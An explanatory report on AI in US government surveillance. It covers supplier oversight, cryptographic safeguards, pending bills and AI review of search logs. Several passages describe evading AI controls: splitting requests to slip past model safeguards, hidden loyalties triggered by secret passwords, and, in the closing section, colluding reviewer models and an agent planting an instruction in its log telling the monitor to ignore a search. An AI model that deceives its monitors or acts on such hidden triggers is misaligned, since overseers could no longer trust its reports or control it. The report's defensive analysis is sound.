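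Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, thinks all the companies keep their military policies vague so their leaders can change course, The Decoder reports. OpenAI banned all military use when she joined in 2021 and had softened the ban by 2024. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons would also end once the technology became reliable enough, though he does not attach that condition to his objection to mass surveillance.

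The Pentagon is right that a private company shouldn't have the final word on surveillance. That justifies choosing another supplier, as Amodei accepted, but it is a much weaker justification for a label that also stops contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. If asking for limits leads to such a label, fewer companies will ask, and the public will hear about fewer questions that the law has left open. American surveillance law already has a better way to handle a reluctant company. A provider that objects to a Section 702 directive can take it to the FISA Court, where a judge decides. An AI company that doubts whether a use of its model is legal has no equivalent process.

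Each side has found allies outside the industry. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting Anthropic (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of advanced models (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

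### What a supplier can see

A company can enforce a limit only if it can tell when a customer breaks it. That is difficult on a classified network, where most of the company's staff can't see the work. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits because the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates *classifiers* (programs that look for forbidden uses), and employees with security clearances help the government and improve the safeguards. This is OpenAI's own description, and no outsider has published a test of it.

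Even if it all works, the company sees only part of an investigation. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone positions in Ohio and asks which phones were near three addresses on three dates. A classifier could detect that the phones were in the United States, but it would have no way to determine that the addresses were protest sites, or whether the agency had bought the positions or obtained them with a warrant. If the analyst split the work into small steps, as Li did to get around the models' safeguards, each request might look harmless on its own. The analyst could also match the phones to names later with ordinary software that OpenAI never sees.

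The number of requests makes this harder. Suppose the Pentagon sends a million a day and 100 of them belong to a forbidden project. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would produce about 1,090 flags a day, and about 8 percent of them would be correct. Checking each flag for ten minutes would take about 23 full-time reviewers, all of whom would need clearances and access to the secret files that explain each request.

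An employee who found a violation would be bound by secrecy, as Senator Wyden was before Snowden's disclosures. The company could complain to the department or, as OpenAI says, terminate the contract. Memorandum 11 tells agencies to make sure that a supplier cannot simply switch the model off, so the agency might keep using it while the two sides argued in private. If the agency used a model that anyone can download, the supplier would have no contract to terminate and would not see how the agency used the model.

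## Technical and legal designs that would make misuse detectable

AI companies often cannot tell what an agency does with their models, so most evidence of misuse has to come from inside the agency. Engineers and lawmakers have proposed ways to produce that evidence, or to make some searches impossible without an outside party's help. Most of these designs would work fairly well against an analyst acting alone, but an agency's leaders are much harder to stop because they can change the software, replace the staff or get the same data another way.

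### Showing analysts less

In *Person of Interest*, officials get a number from the Machine and almost nothing else. A real agency could similarly restrict its analysts to a system that answers only yes or no. That would keep an analyst from browsing through Anna's letters, provided the engineers left no other way in. But each answer can halve the group of people who fit, so 29 well-chosen questions could pick out one person among 330 million. The system would also have to limit the number of questions. Even then, the agency's leaders could order a second system without these limits, much as the government in the series replaces the Machine with Samaritan.

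In the late 1990s William Binney and a few colleagues at the NSA built ThinThread, software that, by their account, encrypted anything that identified an American until the agency obtained a warrant. An analyst could have seen that somebody in Ohio wrote to Rui every week, but not that the writer was Anna. ThinThread also monitored how analysts used the data.

The NSA dropped ThinThread in 2001, shortly before the September 11 attacks, in favour of Trailblazer, a far more expensive project that later failed. Michael Hayden, who ran the agency then, has said that ThinThread could not handle enough data. Binney says the NSA later used parts of it in Stellar Wind without the privacy protections, and the Baltimore Sun reported something similar in 2006, citing unnamed officials. If these accounts are right, the encryption failed to protect privacy because the NSA held the keys and could remove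 it without anyone else's approval.

Anna and Rui could hold the keys themselves by using an end-to-end encrypted messaging app. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that a provider cannot hand over messages it cannot decrypt, although it may still have account details and connection records. It may also hold the keys to a phone's cloud backup. An agency determined to get the messages could hack one of the phones, but hacking everyone's phone would be much harder than sending orders to a few large companies.

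### Searching encrypted phone records

The FBI once caught a bank robber by obtaining records of about 150,000 phones that had been near any of three banks when they were robbed, and finding the one phone that had been near all three. It also collected the numbers of about 150,000 bystanders. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* argues that promising to delete those numbers would not be enough, because the public would have to trust every agent to keep that promise.

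*Private set intersection* finds the items that several lists have in common without revealing the rest. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, built a version for this kind of case. It works like this:

1. A repository holds the three lists. Each phone number is encrypted so that the participating agencies can unlock it only together, and the same number looks different each time it appears.
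2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a new one with a temporary key. The new kind of encryption always turns the same number into the same code.
3. After the last agency has finished, they compare the codes and see which ones appear in all three lists.
4. If only a few match, the agencies unlock those and leave the others encrypted. If too many match, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read any of them.

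The new layers work because the agencies can add them in any order and get the same code. Suppose a phone's number is 5. One agency raises it to the secret power 3, the other uses the secret power 7, and each keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. If the first agency starts, 5 becomes 10 and then 14, and if the second starts, it becomes 17 and then 14. A different phone, number 6, ends up as 4 in either order. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work backwards from the code to the phone's number.

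The original program took nearly two hours to compare 150,000 phones. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, cut this to ten and a half minutes. They also applied the idea to contact chaining. If each phone has 30 contacts, a three-hop chain reaches about 27,000 phones. Their software could collect those phone numbers in encrypted form in under two minutes. The agencies could then compare them with another list and unlock only the numbers on both.

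This would protect nearly all the bystanders, but only if the phone companies and every agency took part. Agencies that all answer to the president are a weak safeguard, since he could order each of them to use its key. It would be better for a court to hold one of the keys. The president could also have the FBI demand the unencrypted lists from the phone companies.

The method also works the same way whatever the lists are for. If an agency used three protests instead of three robberies, it would identify the phones of people who attended all three, who might well be the organisers. A limit on the number of matches would not protect them, because organisers are few. Somebody still has to judge the purpose of the search. The method only matches identifiers, so it could not be used to work out what Anna's letters mean. Running a large language model on encrypted text is possible in principle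 but far too slow for reading a country's mail.

### Splitting the key

An agency could also keep its most sensitive data encrypted and divide the key among several institutions. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each institution knows one other point on the line. Any two institutions can draw the line and find the key, but one alone can't learn anything about the key, because lines through its point can cross the axis anywhere. A more complicated curve can raise the number of institutions needed to three or ten.

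Suppose five institutions hold shares and any three can unlock a file. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of approving an improper search, three or more would approve it less than 1 percent of the time. But they would not be independent if the president could dismiss the people who run them, as he dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. He cannot dismiss judges, so the courts would need to hold enough shares that the executive branch could never reach three without them.

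Splitting the key also slows urgent searches, so any real version would need an emergency procedure, which officials could abuse. Leaders who controlled the collection equipment could bypass the split key by keeping an unencrypted copy of the data.

### Logs that show when someone has edited them

Agencies already log many searches, but whoever runs a log may be able to change it. A *tamper-evident log* makes such changes visible. For each entry, software computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The calculation includes the previous entry's fingerprint, so deleting last month's search for Anna would change every later fingerprint. The agency could send the newest fingerprint to the FISA Court each night. An inspector could later recalculate the chain and compare it with the court's copies, and a mismatch would show that the log had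 been changed. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the searches, so the court would not have to store a list of suspects.

The log for a language model should contain the full prompt and output, the model version and every record the model opened, since models can withhold names they have found.

A tamper-evident log cannot show searches that nobody recorded. Engineers can reduce this problem by making the database refuse any request until the log has an entry for it. But leaders could still evade the log by copying the data to another computer and running a downloadable model there. The official log would then pass every test, and an inspector would have to find the second computer or hear about it from someone who helped set it up.

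### Proving that secret orders follow the rules

In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues at MIT designed a system that would let the public check some facts about sealed surveillance orders in criminal investigations without reading the orders. When a judge signs an order, the court posts a *commitment* in a public record. The commitment hides its contents and prevents anyone from changing them later. Investigators and the company that supplies the data post commitments of their own.

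The investigators can then publish a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, it might show that every account they asked a company about was in the judge's order. When the order becomes public, anyone can compare it with the envelope.

Judges could also publish a combined total without revealing their own numbers. Suppose three judges have signed 4, 7 and 2 orders. The judge with 4 splits it into 7, 9 and −12, keeps the 7 and gives each colleague one of the others. The other two judges do the same with their numbers. Each judge then adds the piece they kept to the two they received and announces the result. The three results add up to 13, but nobody has learned another judge's number.

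This would expose investigators who asked for more than a judge had allowed, and it would help courts keep track of old sealed orders. But the proofs show only that the documents are consistent with each other. They would not have revealed the errors in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, because documents can be consistent and still contain false statements. The system also depends on judges and companies taking part, and an agency that intercepts a cable abroad under Executive Order 12333 may not need either.

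### Models that refuse, and audits for hidden loyalties

A company can train a model to refuse unlawful requests by giving it many examples and rewarding the right response. This could stop an analyst from getting a list of the president's critics. Training is less useful when legality depends on facts the model cannot check, such as whether an official who claims to have a warrant has one. In those cases the database could withhold Anna's letters unless the request carries a digital signature that only the court can produce, so the safeguard would not depend on the model's judgement.

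Refusals would not stop leaders who can retrain or replace the model, and Memorandum 11 could give them a reason to demand a version that refuses less.

Audits address the opposite problem, a model that obeys someone it shouldn't. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams could examine the training data and the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and all three succeeded. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. An outside auditor would therefore probably need much more access than an ordinary customer gets.

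Auditors with good access may still miss the loyalty if it stays dormant until someone gives a signal. If the signal were a random ten-letter password, there would be about 141 trillion possibilities, too many to guess. Auditors would have to find traces of it in the weights or the training data, and a careful plotter would try to remove those traces. An audit also covers only the version they examined, so inspectors could record a fingerprint of its weights and periodically check that the agency was still running the same model.

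A president who wanted a model loyal to himself would not need to hide that from auditors he appointed. Audits can catch a plotter at the company supplying the model, but they could catch the president only if someone outside the executive branch carried them out.

### What the main bills would change

Unless a law requires the technical designs, an agency can decline to use them. The broadest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), which Ron Wyden introduced in March with another Democrat and two Republicans. It would renew Section 702 until April 2030 and add a warrant rule, a limit on buying data and stronger oversight.

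Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* also describes a House bill from Republican Thomas Massie that would apply more widely than Section 702. A narrower Senate bill, the *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026*, concerns people who never learn they were targets in a criminal investigation.

| Bill | Main checks | Latest known position |
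|---|---|---|
| Government Surveillance Reform Act (S. 4082) | A warrant to open Americans' messages, a record of every search, limits on buying data, technical advisers for the FISA Court | In the Senate Judiciary Committee since 12 March |
| House renewal of Section 702 (S. 1318) | Monthly reviews by ODNI of every FBI search for a US person, approval by lawyers, and criminal penalties, with no warrant rule | Passed the House in April, but the Senate refused to take it up in June |
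| Surveillance Accountability Act (H.R. 8470) | Probable cause before federal law enforcement opens Americans' private digital data | In the House Judiciary Committee since 23 April |
| Government Surveillance Transparency Act (S. 3918) | Eventual notice to targets of criminal surveillance orders | In the Senate Judiciary Committee since 25 February |

Modern Action, a site that helps people write to Congress about bills, lists no action on Wyden's bill after its referral to the committee. Any of the four bills that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That may not hurt them much, because Demand Progress, which organised the coalition letter about the defence bill, expects supporters of a warrant rule to have more leverage in the new Congress.

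Each legal design in these debates relies on somebody's cooperation:

| Design | What it would stop | Who must cooperate | How leaders could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a model's reading as a query | Profiling Americans before anyone asks about them | Agencies, which would have to record what their models read | Describe the reading as indexing or maintenance |
| A warrant for searches about Americans | Opening Anna's letters without evidence against her | Agents and judges | Claim an emergency, or search for Rui and keep reading |
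| A ban on buying data | Tracking Anna with records from her weather app | Every agency that buys or shares such data | Accept the data as a gift, or get it from a foreign partner |
| Independent technical staff | Misleading descriptions of software to judges and committees | The agency, which must give them access | Refuse them security clearances, or show them a different system |

Wyden's bill defines a query as any search, by a person or by software, that uses at least one term to retrieve information collected under Section 702. The definition includes searches within a smaller set of results, so it would cover the FBI's filter tools. A court would probably count a prompt to an AI model as a query too, because the prompt contains words that the model uses to find messages.

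The warrant rule applies if a search term is associated with an American, or if finding information about Americans is a significant purpose of the search. An analyst who asked about protests linked to a foreign group could claim to have been looking for foreigners, but that claim would be much weaker if the analyst asked again after the first search returned mostly Americans. The rule also protects anyone known or believed to be in the United States, so the Portuguese student below Anna would get the same protection as Anna, but Rui would not.

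The bill doesn't mention a model that reads and labels everyone's mail overnight without a prompt. The government could argue that no one had used any terms or retrieved anything, and the FISA Court's exception for processing might survive. Restore the Fourth's proposal to treat all such reading as a query would settle the matter but would also cover harmless indexing. A narrower rule could forbid labels about politics or religion and require agencies to register each run with the court.

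The agency would have to record each search's terms and date, the employee responsible and the facts that justified it. If software ran the search, the agency would have to attribute it to the officer who caused it. An analyst who sent an AI agent to investigate Rui would therefore be responsible for every search the agent ran. That part of the bill doesn't require the agency to record the search results or make the log tamper-evident.

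A separate part of the U.S. Senate bill would bar federal law enforcement from buying Americans' personal data, with exceptions for things like background checks, and from obtaining it through another agency that had bought it. The ban would cover anonymised records that someone could link to a person, so a broker could not avoid it by selling Anna's movements under an advertising number. *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Lofgren, one of the sponsors, says the bill would also require federal law enforcement to get a warrant for records of people's conversations with chatbots.

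Immigration and border agencies have spent tens of millions of dollars on commercial surveillance, according to Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI’s Warrantless Wiretap Access*. One contract, for a Thomson Reuters database, was worth $22.8 million. The Border Patrol also has access to a face-recognition database of more than 60 billion images taken from the web.

The FISA Court would have to appoint an adviser with technical expertise whenever the government wanted to use a new technology, unless the judges explained in writing why the case did not involve a new technology. The adviser could ask how a language model selects which messages to return, and whether the government's description matches the software. Such an adviser might have helped between 2006 and 2009, when the NSA gave the court inaccurate descriptions of its phone-matching system. But advisers can see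 classified files only if they are eligible for access, and the executive branch controls most clearances.

The bill would also make it easier for Anna to sue. It would give standing to anyone with a reasonable basis to believe that officials were violating their rights, so she would no longer need a leaked document to prove that the NSA held her letters.

### Security objections to a warrant rule

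Grayer (2026) reports in *What to know about the government's key spy powers* that national security officials credit Section 702 with stopping terrorist attacks, fentanyl shipments and ransomware, and argue that the war with Iran makes it more necessary. These are good reasons to keep collecting foreigners' messages, but weaker reasons to let agents search those messages for information about Americans without a judge's approval.

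In December 2023, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told senators that requiring a warrant would amount to a ban in practice, because agents often search before they have enough evidence for a court, and when they do have enough, the paperwork takes too long. If Anna's name turned up in an arrested smuggler's phone, a quick search might show that she was only Rui's cousin. Under a warrant rule, an agent with no evidence against her could not open her letters to find that out.

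*Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports Wyden's bill, replies that agents with real evidence of a threat could usually meet the standard. The group also cites the oversight board's 2023 finding that agencies had not shown searches for Americans to have "nearly as significant value as the Section 702 program overall". The Zazi case fits that finding, because the NSA found his email by watching a foreigner, which a warrant rule would not have prevented. Once the FBI had read that email, it would have had a strong case for a warrant to look for more.

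The number of searches is a more practical worry, though Wyden's bill would not require a warrant for every search. The FBI used 7,413 search terms for Americans in 2025, about 30 each working day, while the government had only 606 targets under individual probable-cause orders all year. The bill requires a warrant only to open the results, so an agent whose search found nothing would not need one. Several terms may also concern the same person. The bill makes exceptions for emergencies, consent and defence against hacking, which would cover many of the searches agents make to protect victims.

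The rule still has a real drawback in cases like the smuggler's phone, where an early search might clear someone or reveal a plot. There are no public figures on how often that happens. Because a search for Rui would not need a warrant, the rule might also encourage agents to read all of Rui's mail by hand, as some FBI staff reportedly do already.

### Using AI to review the searches

Justice Department staff can read the records of a few thousand searches a year. If analysts start using AI agents that each make hundreds of searches, human reviewers will not keep up, but an agency could have another model review every log entry.

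Software could review searches better than human inspectors in some ways. Inspectors often check searches one at a time, but software could read an analyst's whole history together with the case files. It might detect that 40 harmless-looking questions added up to a search for protest organisers, or that the same reason appeared word for word in 300 requests. It would also be cheap enough to review every search instead of a sample.

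But if the reviewing model came from the same company as the model that wrote the justifications, it might accept them even when they were wrong, and both models could have the same hidden loyalty. An agency should therefore use a different supplier's model for review, and that model should check the original evidence as well as the stated reason. The reviewing model should also treat the log as evidence and never as instructions, because an agent could write a line in its own record telling the reviewer to ignore the search.

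The bigger problem is that the agency runs the software, so its leaders could set it to raise fewer alerts, exclude a secret project from review or ignore what it found. Someone outside the agency could test for this by planting fake improper searches. Suppose a technical adviser to the FISA Court planted 50 in a year and the agency suppressed one alert in five at random. The chance that all 50 alerts would reach the adviser is 0.8^50, or about 0.001 percent. Even if all 50 arrived, the software could still be missing up to about 6 percent of similar searches.

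The test works only if the agency can't tell the planted searches from real ones. It would also miss leaders who suppressed alerts about only one project, if the adviser had planted no searches there. To find that project, the adviser would need a complete list of the agency's systems, which the agency itself would supply.
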